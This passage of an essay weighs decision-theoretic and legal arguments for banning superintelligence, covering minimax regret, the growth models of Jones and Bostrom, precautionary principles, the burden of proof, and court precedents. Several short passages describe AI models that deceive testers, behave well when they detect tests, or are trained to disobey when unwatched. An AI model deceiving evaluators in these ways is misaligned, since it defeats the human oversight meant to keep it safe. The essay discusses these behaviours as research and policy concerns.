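Another rule for people who don't trust probabilities is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines the regret of an action as the difference between its result and the best result available in the same situation. People miss out on B if they don't build a system that would have been aligned, and they lose L if they build a misaligned one. The rule therefore recommends building when B is greater than L.

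Minimax regret ignores p, as maximin does, but it takes the possible gain into account. It gives the same answer as expected value with p set at 50%. Minimax regret and maximin both support a ban when the loss exceeds the gain, but only maximin does when the gain is larger.

If alignment is impossible, not building causes no regret and every rule forbids building. But someone may be unsure whether an aligned superintelligence is possible, and classical decision theory requires them to count it as either possible or impossible. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, let people give each situation a number between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs among the possibilities. Suppose B is 10 and L is 5. Ordinary minimax regret recommends building, because the maximum regret is 10 from not building and 5 from building. If we count misalignment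 fully but give alignment only 0.3, the regret from not building falls to 3, and the rule recommends a ban. These numbers aren't probabilities and don't have to add up to one, but choosing them is as subjective as choosing probabilities.

### When the evidence supports only a range

People who can't settle on one probability may still be able to give a range. Suppose the evidence supports any value of p from 0.2 to 0.95. Every value in this range leads to the same decision unless the threshold p* falls inside it, in which case the decision depends on how people deal with the conflicting answers.

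One approach is to judge building by its lowest expected value in the range, as the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. Another is to apply minimax regret to the expected values, which means comparing p* with the midpoint of the range, here 57.5%. In the table below, the gain is always 1.

| Loss L | Threshold p* | Expected value of building | Judged by the lowest value | Minimax regret |
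|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | −3.8 to 0.7 | Don't build | Don't build |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 to 0.9 | Don't build | Build |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.12 to 0.945 | Build | Build |

A third approach allows either choice when different values in the range support different choices, which leaves the decision to politics. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) reports that decision science has no agreed method for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can quantify.

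A rule that judges by the lowest value is cautious, but evidence can still satisfy it. With a loss of 5, the low end of the probability range has to rise from 20% to 83%, a 20-fold increase in the odds. Passing a test that every aligned system passes, but only one in 20 misaligned systems passes, would be enough.

Unprovability matters here because it may keep the low end of the range from rising. If people accept every value of p above zero as reasonable, no imperfect test can satisfy the rule, because some starting values will always be too low for the test to raise enough. The rule then gives the same answer as maximin. Its answer therefore depends largely on whether the range should include extremely pessimistic values, which a theorem about what can be proved doesn't settle.

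### The value of waiting

Building a superintelligence may be irreversible, while people who wait can usually still build one later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar choice, between preserving a natural area and developing it. They showed that if people may later learn more about the area's value, developing it now has an extra drawback, because they lose the chance to use what they learn. This is true even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

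Suppose p is 0.9, B is 1 and L is 5. Building now has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Now suppose that waiting would give people a perfect test of alignment but reduce the expected value by c. They would then build only if the system was aligned, so waiting is worth 0.9 − c. Waiting is better if c is less than 0.5, the expected loss that the test would prevent. So even someone who would rather build now than never build may prefer to wait.

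An imperfect test is worth less. If 20% of misaligned systems pass it, waiting is worth 0.8 − c, so c has to be below 0.4. If every misaligned system passes, the test gives no reason to wait. Supporters of a temporary ban who also say that nobody will ever be able to tell whether a superintelligence is aligned therefore can't defend the delay as time to find out.

Supporters of a prohibition can still defend it as time to find better methods, which could raise p, the probability that the system is aligned, even if nobody could check the result. If research raised p from 0.9 to 0.95, the expected value of building would rise from 0.4 to 0.7, so waiting would be worthwhile if the delay lost no more than 0.3 in value.

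How much a delay helps depends on how quickly safety research progresses, which nobody knows. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company under two rules: the risk of catastrophe may never exceed about 1% a month, and no advance may come more than a year late. At full speed, the risk of catastrophe over the whole period is 75%. To meet the monthly limit, safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes about three months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety research.

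The company can't meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. In one plan that can meet them, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research. By the time it resumes developing AI at the usual pace, its computing power has grown, so development takes a smaller share and the company can use the rest for more safety research. This plan works only if safety research is somewhat more productive than the 57% minimum, and at the lowest productivity that is enough, it cuts the total risk to 8%. These figures rest on forecasters' judgments, not measurements. If the loss is five times the gain, a risk of 8% is acceptable by expected value, but it is four times the maximum that Aaronson's standard allows.

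People can also learn by building more powerful systems, because some dangers may appear only in those systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who doesn't know what a company knows or how much it cares about harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the company may scale up the technology in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. But in their model, the regulator can stop a harmful technology at the level it has reached, which is little help if the first dangerous superintelligence kills everyone.

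Waiting is also harder when several companies are competing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally. The risk then cancels out of each company's decision about when to deploy, so even a much larger catastrophe wouldn't deter any of them, though everyone might be better off waiting. This is an argument for a binding rule rather than voluntary restraint.

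### Jones on growth and extinction

So far, B and L have been arbitrary numbers. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to estimate them from how people value money and their own lives. In the simpler of his two models (*The A.I. Dilemma*, 2023), AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He made up the 1% to illustrate the trade-off.

His rule is to keep using the AI until

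v(c) = g / δ,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, people should continue until v reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, v rises slowly, and people should use the AI for 40 years. They would then be 55 times richer, after running a one in three risk of extinction. If well-being instead levels off at a moderate rate, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, because g/δ is then only 5.

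In his second model, people take the whole risk at once. They should use the AI if (1 − δ) times their welfare with it exceeds their welfare without it, which is the rule from the payoff table in another form. The table below gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking. A higher number in the first column means extra money loses its value faster.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
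|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When risk aversion is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth isn't worth much risk, because money can only improve a life so much. Longer lives are worth much more risk. Dying from AI is the same loss to a person as dying from cancer, so a large enough reduction in one risk can make up for an increase in the other.

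Other assumptions lead to very different limits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers AI that raises growth to 30% a year and finds that, with risk aversion of 1.5, society should accept a one-time extinction risk of at most 0.0028%, or about one in 36,000. Jones also acknowledges leaving out safety research, which might favor delay. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many people think extinction is worse.

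### Bostrom on timing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the risk of extinction from AI, now argues that people should often accept a high risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects Hunt and Yampolskiy's comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette. He compares it instead to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

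In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. An aligned superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise that average to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x is below about 97%. In the payoff table, B is 1,360 years and L is 40, so p* is only 3%. If an aligned superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, p* would be 67%.

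He then considers when to launch. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and at a lower rate m₁ after a successful one, while safety research reduces the risk of a disastrous launch at a rate r. Life expectancy is highest if people wait until that risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk falls by 10% a year, they should launch when it reaches 19%. If it falls by 50% a year, they should wait until it reaches 3%. But if it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch with a 69% chance of killing everyone, because too many people would die while waiting for something safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times for different starting risks:

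| Yearly fall in risk | 20% risk at the start | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

These results can change sharply with the assumptions. For example, if the risk is 50% and safety research makes no progress, discounting later years of life by 3% a year changes the advice from launching now to never launching. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the advice changes back to launching now.

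Bostrom thinks safety research would speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly until then and pausing before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. In one version, researchers also run tests during the pause, and a system with an 80% risk of catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time. This version assumes that a dangerous system won't recognize the tests and behave well in them.

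He doesn't claim that the models justify a particular policy, and he lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving research underground or turning into a permanent ban that nobody intended.

### Whose gains and losses count

Bostrom counts only people already alive and leaves future generations for later work. Suppose that someone cares only about whether humanity survives, that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of wiping it out each year, and that an aligned superintelligence would remove them. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, then by the same method they should wait about 38 years and launch when the risk is 0.9%. In Bostrom's model, with the same starting risk and rate of progress, the best time to launch is after nine years, when the risk is 19%. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for future people if they make extinction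 less likely.

Caring about the future doesn't always lead to so much caution. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also counts humanity's long-term future, but finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble. In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk toward zero if AI makes people richer but doesn't help them live longer. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because many more people would get to live long lives. That result assumes that medicine would never lower the death rate without AI. If it eventually would, people would lose much less by waiting.

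An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A plan that was certain to kill 97% of people but gave the rest 1,400 years each would be acceptable under Bostrom's simplest model, because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. His later models give less weight to additional years in an already long life, but the adjustment he uses would, on its own, lower the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%.

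People of different ages would also choose differently. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with eight years left to live should launch now and someone with 60 years left should wait about 13 years. He argues that giving priority to the worst off would favor an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. But young people would bear much of the risk of launching earlier.

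In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. People might be wrong about their own interests, but he doesn't think that entitles anyone to gamble with their lives. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply to other critics points out that governments usually consider even fewer people than Bostrom does, since they give little weight to foreigners or to people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but it doesn't give a country the right to risk foreigners' lives.

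Häggström also criticizes Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. In his 2025 paper, he imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing them all. Unlike the driver, AI companies have never asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, because a single person could refuse. Häggström therefore suggests requiring agreement from a solid majority of the world's population. The *Statement on Superintelligence* similarly requires strong public support as well as scientific agreement. A developer who had shown that p was above the threshold would still need that support.

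## Precautionary principles, the burden of proof and existing law

Long before AI, governments faced dangers that nobody could prove or rule out. Many turned to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action against serious harm before the harm is certain. The best-known versions disagree about building a superintelligence that might be aligned but cannot be shown to be, although the slogan "better safe than sorry" seems to count against it. Courts have been wary of the strictest versions.

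### Three versions of the principle

At the 1992 Earth Summit, governments adopted the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under its Principle 15, states that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not postpone cost-effective measures for lack of "full scientific certainty".

In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists agreed on a stronger version at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which helped organize the meeting, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement calls for precautions even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

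The strictest version of the precautionary principle forbids anything that could end in catastrophe. In the philosopher Martin Peterson's formulation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, decision-makers must rule out any option that has a probability above zero of an outcome worse than some fixed level.

The philosopher Neil Manson showed in 2002 that all precautionary principles have the same three parts: a kind of harm, a level of evidence that an activity could cause it, and a remedy.

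| Version | Harm | Evidence needed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures, without delay |
| Wingspread | A threat to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Precautions, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| Catastrophe filter | Anything worse than a fixed level | Any probability above zero | Strike out the option |

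The Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle doesn't require a ban on superintelligence, because a government could comply by paying for safety research. It would stop a company from objecting that nobody has proved its superintelligence would be misaligned. Critics call this version trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. But people did use the lack of proof that asbestos causes lung disease as a reason not to act, so even this weak version would have made a difference.

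The Wingspread version of the precautionary principle requires an activity's proponents to show that it is safe, so whether it leads to a ban on superintelligence, and for how long, depends on the standard of evidence. The rule applies only to activities that raise a threat of harm, so supporters of a ban need some reason to think superintelligence is dangerous before they can ask anyone to show that it is safe.

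Only the catastrophe filter moves directly from unprovability to a ban. If nobody can reduce the probability of misalignment to zero, and misalignment could cause extinction, the filter rules out building a superintelligence, without requiring an estimate of how likely misalignment is. No evidence could lift the ban, because even an excellent safety case leaves some chance of a mistake.

The United Nations came close to a general rule of this kind in its 1982 World Charter for Nature. Under the charter, activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects, as Sunstein (2003) notes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. Applied to AI, the rule would forbid far more than superintelligence, because nobody fully understands what today's language models might do.

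A rule against building anything uncertain also requires deciding what counts as uncertain, and people disagree about that. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) describes this problem in proposals not to build any AI that might be conscious. Some researchers confidently rule out consciousness in current language models and others don't, so they can't agree on which systems the rule covers.

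McClelland suggests asking whether an AI has any states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, which is easier than determining consciousness itself. If it has none, it cannot suffer, whether or not it is conscious. For alignment, a comparable question is whether a system is capable of causing a catastrophe. If it isn't, it can be safe enough to use even if nobody knows whether it is aligned. This could exempt many weaker systems from a ban, but probably not a superintelligence.

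### The paralysis objection

Sunstein's main objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle is that they forbid everything, including the precautions. A ban on superintelligence could also end in catastrophe. A pandemic that an aligned superintelligence would have stopped might kill everyone, or two nuclear powers might go to war over a suspected secret project. These outcomes may be unlikely, but the catastrophe filter rules out any option with a nonzero chance of catastrophe. It therefore rules out the ban as well as superintelligence, leaving no options.

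Manson's version of the objection resembles a reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth pursuing. The reply is that there could also be a god who punishes believers, and if a bare possibility is enough to justify belief, this one is an equally strong reason not to believe.

Defenders of the precautionary principle have several replies. One is to apply it only to severe dangers, which answers objections about minor side effects but doesn't help here, because the possible catastrophes on both sides are severe. Another is to count only the danger that prompted the decision. On this view, doctors who give antibiotics before surgery are taking a precaution against infection, even though the drugs may breed resistant bacteria. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*,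 sees no good reason to ignore plausible harms just because the precaution causes them.

Some philosophers reply instead that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it. Steel answers that a government also acts when it imposes a regulation, so the regulation's harms count as harms it causes. The philosophers' reply is stronger when applied to a company deciding whether to build a superintelligence, because the company can refrain from acting, while a government has to act against other people to enforce a ban.

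A more promising reply is to require a minimum of evidence before a danger counts. Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's own dangers meet the same minimum. His solution is to adjust the three parts of the principle until they meet two demands:

- *Consistency*: the version that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- *Efficiency*: among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the less costly.

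He would first choose a level of safety, then use the least demanding standard of evidence that gives a consistent answer. Bare possibility is too weak a standard for superintelligence, as the paralysis objection shows. A stricter standard would require a credible account of how the harm would happen, with evidence for its main steps. Supporters of a ban could then point to models that behave differently when they detect a test. The claim that a ban would leave humanity defenseless against a pandemic seems weaker, since people have other ways to fight pandemics.

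Whether a ban passes the consistency test also depends on how a government enforces it. Inspections of data centers might pass, but air strikes on a nuclear power's data centers would create a credible danger of nuclear war, so the same principle would count against them. Steel gives preemptive war as an example of a precaution the principle may be unable to justify. Efficiency favors a ban on superintelligence alone over a ban on all advanced AI, if the narrower ban protects people equally well.

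The precautionary principle can avoid the paralysis objection by requiring evidence of danger. Unprovability alone doesn't meet that requirement, because the fact that nobody can show a system to be aligned isn't evidence that it is misaligned. Supporters also have to explain how misalignment would arise, which is part of the argument from likelihood, although they need much less than a prediction that it will probably happen.

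How much evidence short of proof should justify a ban is a matter of judgment, but a very low standard has odd results. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) observes that horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 and already threaten their own survival. He suggests that general intelligence itself may be the danger, in which case even a well-aligned system would be dangerous. He concludes that we have a duty to be cautious, not that AI research should end. If an argument this speculative were enough to justify a ban, even a perfect proof of alignment would not be enough to lift the ban.

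### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to find a version of the precautionary principle that is neither trivial nor paralyzing. In 2006 he defended maximin as a precautionary principle for cases that meet Rawls's three conditions, which concern likelihoods, gains and unacceptable outcomes, and a fourth condition that the outcomes be realistic, so that only credible threats count.

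Superintelligence clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, because a misaligned one could kill everyone.

It may also meet the condition about likelihoods, and unprovability helps supporters of a ban most here. If misaligned systems pass every test, test results can't correct anyone's initial estimate of the danger. Still, many people, including MIRI's leaders, think they can estimate the danger without a proof either way. The condition fails for anyone who trusts such an estimate, though someone who trusts one as high as MIRI's doesn't need maximin to support a ban.

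*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. People may be unable to assign precise probabilities and therefore decide as if the probabilities were unfavorable, or they may give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities. Unprovability is relevant only to the first reason, because someone who gives extinction extra weight would oppose a known risk of one in 1,000 as firmly as an unknown one.

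Whether the threat is realistic is a factual dispute that no theorem about proof can settle, and nobody has defined "realistic" very well. Dominitz and Manski object that telling people to consider only realistic or credible possibilities merely moves the vagueness into those words. They propose treating possibility as a matter of degree, but this can't simply replace Gardiner's condition, because they find that a version of maximin weighted by degree of possibility often violates requirements they consider reasonable.

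The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. At today's death rate, about 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year ban, and an aligned superintelligence might save many of them. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that controllable AI tools can deliver many of the benefits. In Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate published in November 2025, he mentions AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, and self-driving cars, which he expects to save more than a million lives a year. If he is right, a ban would give up only the benefits that these tools can't provide.

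The loss from a ban could still be large. Suppose a superintelligence available today would prevent 40% of deaths over the next 20 years and narrower tools would prevent 30%. A ban over that period would then result in 120 million more deaths, which is 10% of the 1.2 billion expected. Nobody knows the real percentages, but people can't disregard a loss anywhere near that size. On the same assumptions, a two-year delay would result in a tenth as many additional deaths, and the number of deaths from a permanent ban would grow with every generation.

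The economist Jonathan Aldred instead reads the condition as allowing large gains, provided the catastrophe is so bad that no gain could make up for it. Many people feel that way about extinction. But anyone who accepts this reading should refuse every realistic risk of extinction, however large the benefit, and plenty of people would take some such risk for a much longer life.

Steel's summary of the conditions adds that the precaution must be sure to prevent the catastrophe, which a ban is not. If there is a realistic chance that someone will build a misaligned superintelligence in secret despite the ban, maximin no longer favors the ban. An expected-value calculation could still favor it, because even an imperfect ban may greatly reduce the risk.

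Steel also doubts that Gardiner's principle is useful even where it applies. If a precaution has almost no downside and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, nearly every decision rule recommends it. The principle therefore best fits a short, well-enforced delay, where it is least needed because other rules would recommend the delay anyway.

Sunstein asks for less than Gardiner. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he recommends precautions against worst-case scenarios for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a true catastrophe. Politicians delay when the burdens of acting are immediate and the benefits come much later. Sometimes nobody can assign probabilities. The second reason seems to apply to superintelligence, since a ban would immediately cost AI companies money, while voters would never see the catastrophe it had prevented.

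Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) makes a case for waiting when harms are irreversible, similar to Arrow and Fisher's. It compares taking a precaution to buying an option to prevent the harm later. Sunstein's principle doesn't support taking a precaution no matter how great the burden, so it gives a reason for a temporary ban but doesn't guarantee that a ban is the right precaution.

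### Who has to show what

By 2023, outside teams had started to test AI models for dangerous abilities, and the Wingspread idea of shifting the burden of proof had entered the debate about these evaluations. Some people thought companies should be free to release any model in which the testers found nothing wrong. In *Reframing the burden of proof*, a post on LessWrong, the policy researcher Akash Wasil called this a dangerous precedent. He wanted developers to provide evidence that their models are safe, and a government or government-approved body to review that evidence.

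A commenter objected that the obvious reading of this rule was a ban on all AI development, because nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. Another suggested the term "burden of evidence" instead. Wasil denied proposing a ban, but as an example of sufficient evidence, he suggested that developers should fully or nearly fully understand how a model makes its decisions. Nobody understood the leading models that well, so in practice this standard would have blocked many systems besides superintelligence.

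Defenders of the precautionary principle mostly reject the literal reading too, under which the proponent of an activity has to prove with absolute certainty that it is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common misconception. The proponent has to meet a set threshold, and the activity is forbidden until then. Under the opposite rule, the activity is allowed until its opponents meet a threshold for harm.

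Who bears the burden of proof also affects what people find out. A company has a reason to study its product if it must show that the product is safe, but it may prefer not to know if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri suggests sharing the burden, so that opponents of an activity provide some evidence of serious harm and its proponents provide information about it.

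Regulators could also ask for the wrong evidence. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger worried that catching a deceptive model might be harder than training an honest one, because the deceptive model would try to avoid detection. If the law defined safety as passing behavioral tests, companies might have little reason to work on making models honest. Wasil agreed that a developer should be able to rely on evidence about how it trained a model.

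*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators set a maximum for each kind of risk and require developers to show that they stay below it. Its illustrative limits are a one in 100,000 chance of a widespread loss of control and a one in 1,000 chance of an unprecedented concentration of power. Developers could draw their evidence from a model's behavior, its internal workings or its training.

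One suggested test addresses the problem of systems that look alike from outside. Testers would assemble, say, 100 models that behave identically on a set of inputs, having trained some of the models to disobey whenever their inputs suggest that nobody is watching. Developers would have to identify the deceptive models by examining only their internal workings. Passing would be real evidence that the developers' inspection tools work, though mostly on the kinds of deception that the testers knew how to create.

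The proposal might amount to a ban even though it does not require certainty. In 2024 Wasil and his colleagues knew of no research on models' internal workings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. A risk limit of one in 100,000 is also hard to meet when the safety argument itself may be wrong. The limit would have to cover all systems together, because the risks from individual systems add up.

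Tegmark defends a similar rule in his debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tegmark wants an "FDA for AI", modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. He thinks legislators don't need to define superintelligence. In his view, they can list the harms that society won't accept, such as the overthrow of the government, and bar a company from launching a system until it persuades independent experts that the system won't cause those harms.

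Ball replies that most approval systems don't require anyone to prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, for example that the metal in a turbine meets a certain standard, rather than proof that the plane won't crash. He doubts that anyone can write such statements for a system as general as advanced AI. Tegmark accepts the description of aviation but says the government ultimately wants a figure, such as the average number of flight hours before a failure. Nobody has component standards for superintelligence or a way to measure a comparable figure.

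Ball also expects industries threatened by AI to use such an agency to block useful systems, perhaps by demanding that a model not cause job losses. He thinks that writing rules before people have experience with a technology locks in false assumptions. He adds that researchers may have to build large parts of a superintelligence to learn whether it is safe. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do that, and he fears that such a monopoly could lead to tyranny.

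Ball's alternative is to let companies release new technology unless they are reckless, make them pay for the harm they cause, and develop standards from experience. Robert Wiblin quotes him as saying that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". When Ball pointed out that a company would be liable for deaths caused by a superintelligence, Tegmark asked whom it would pay if everyone were dead. Ball conceded that liability doesn't work for harms of that size.

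Much of the disagreement between Ball and Tegmark comes from their different estimates of the risk. Ball puts the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at roughly 0.01%, while Tegmark puts the chance of losing control at over 90% without something like an FDA for AI. But even Ball's figure is ten times the limit that *Affirmative safety* suggests for loss of control. If it applied to a single superintelligence, that system would exceed the limit. Ball therefore has to reject either that limit or the demand that developers meet one in advance, and he rejects the demand. He thinks those who propose an approval system bear a heavy burden of proof too, because such a system has large costs and is hard to reform once it exists.

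### Risks that nobody can rule out in court

In *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, Applegate writes that one of the principle's core policies is to restrict activities whose effects are uncertain but potentially serious until the uncertainty is largely resolved. This assumes that it can be resolved. Courts have had to decide what happens when some uncertainty will always remain.

In 1998 the Council of the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The Council feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people and make related medicines useless. The EU's own scientific advisers had found no immediate risk, and Pfizer, which made the drug, sued. In 2002 the Court of First Instance upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99). It ruled that the EU may act without conclusive evidence, but not on a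 purely hypothetical risk. It also rejected zero risk as a standard, since nobody can prove that an antibiotic in animal feed carries no present or future danger.

A ban on superintelligence would probably fail this test if it rested only on the impossibility of proving superintelligence safe. It could pass if it also relied on evidence of danger, even if that evidence was incomplete and official advisers disagreed about it. The court accepted that the EU had enough evidence when it had some data on how resistance spreads.

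The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body made a similar distinction in 1998, in *EC – Hormones*. The European Communities had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained. WTO rules require countries to base food safety measures on a risk assessment. The Appellate Body held that this assessment doesn't cover the theoretical uncertainty that always remains because science can't show that a substance will never do harm. The Europeans lost because they had not properly assessed the specific risk from hormone residues in meat.

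The same ruling still lets governments rely on a respected minority of scientists, especially when lives are at stake. In a dispute over Australian salmon later that year, the Appellate Body added that a country may even aim for zero risk once it has identified a real risk. For superintelligence, this would mean that unprovability can't justify starting a ban, but a government that had identified a credible threat could set a very high standard for ending one. WTO food-safety rules don't apply to AI, so these rulings only suggest how a similar court might reason.

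American workplace law required more proof from the regulator. In the late 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukemia at high doses, and OSHA assumed that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens wrote for four justices that "safe" doesn't mean free of risk, and that OSHA first had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not to exist.

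A ban on superintelligence might survive this rule, because a "significant" risk can be quite improbable. Stevens wrote that a reasonable person might well consider a one in 1,000 chance of death from inhaling gasoline vapor significant, unlike a one in a billion chance of cancer from chlorinated water. A regulator would therefore have to show that a risk of perhaps one in 1,000 probably exists, not that catastrophe is probable. Justice Marshall warned in dissent that even this requirement would keep regulators from acting when the science is uncertain. Nobody could calculate such a figure for superintelligence as OSHA might have done for benzene.

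Congress has sometimes chosen a much stricter rule. The Delaney Clause of 1958 forbids any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, and a similar clause covers dyes. In the 1980s the FDA tried to allow the dye Orange No. 17, after estimating its lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion. A federal appeals court ruled in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) that the law made no exception for trivial risks. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" that they would cause no harm.

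The Delaney Clause shows that a legislature can adopt a rule close to zero risk and that courts will enforce it. But the rule applies only to substances already found to cause cancer. An additive whose effects are unknown falls under the general requirement that its maker show it to be safe, which the FDA's regulations define as a reasonable certainty that it is not harmful. The regulations also state that nobody can establish the absolute harmlessness of any substance.

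Under these precedents, the impossibility of certainty is not enough on its own to justify a ban. This weakens Hunt and Yampolskiy's demand for more than probabilistic confidence. It matters less for Cohen and colleagues, who object that people don't yet have good evidence. The WTO judges set aside the uncertainty that remains after scientists have studied a substance properly. Nobody has studied a superintelligence, so the uncertainty about its alignment goes beyond that.

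The rulings also limited agencies and governments acting under existing statutes and treaties. The benzene decision interpreted a law that Congress could have written differently. If Congress itself banned superintelligence, courts would probably ask only whether it had a rational reason, unless the ban infringed a constitutional right. EU legislators have less discretion, because EU courts also check whether a measure is proportionate.

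### The comparison with drug approval

Drug approval is the strongest precedent for putting the burden of proof on developers, because the FDA can keep a new drug off the market without showing that it is dangerous. Tegmark's main example is thalidomide, a medicine for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide but at most a few dozen in the United States, where FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it because the company had not shown that it was safe. The low American toll supports Tegmark's argument better than his mistaken claim that more than 100,000 American babies were born without arms or legs because of the drug.

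The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its harms rather than demanding certainty, and it will approve a dangerous drug for patients who would otherwise die. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. The purpose of drug approval is to separate good products from bad ones. A requirement that no superintelligence could ever meet would not serve that purpose, even though it would take the same form.

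Drug companies can also gather the evidence safely. They start with animals, then give small doses to a few dozen volunteers, and stop if something goes wrong. If the FDA approves a bad drug anyway, it can withdraw the drug later. A developer can test weaker AI systems this way, but there may be no way to test a superintelligence on a small scale first, and a misaligned one might behave well until nobody could withdraw it. This makes a demand for evidence before launch more reasonable than it is for drugs, but much harder to satisfy.

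Nuclear licensing is closer than drug approval to what supporters of a ban want, because a power company needs permission before it builds a reactor, while a drug company may make a new compound before anyone approves it. Tegmark points out that the power company must first calculate that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can do that calculation because they know how reactors fail. For a superintelligence, the same rule would forbid construction until someone had a comparable theory of how training produces goals.

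## What the proposed bans would accept as grounds for lifting them

None of the bans proposed in 2025 and 2026 requires a theory of how training produces goals. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* and the treaty drafted by MIRI researchers would allow superintelligence once certain conditions were met. The bills now before the US Congress and the British Parliament would ban it indefinitely, including aligned systems.

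### Bans that could end

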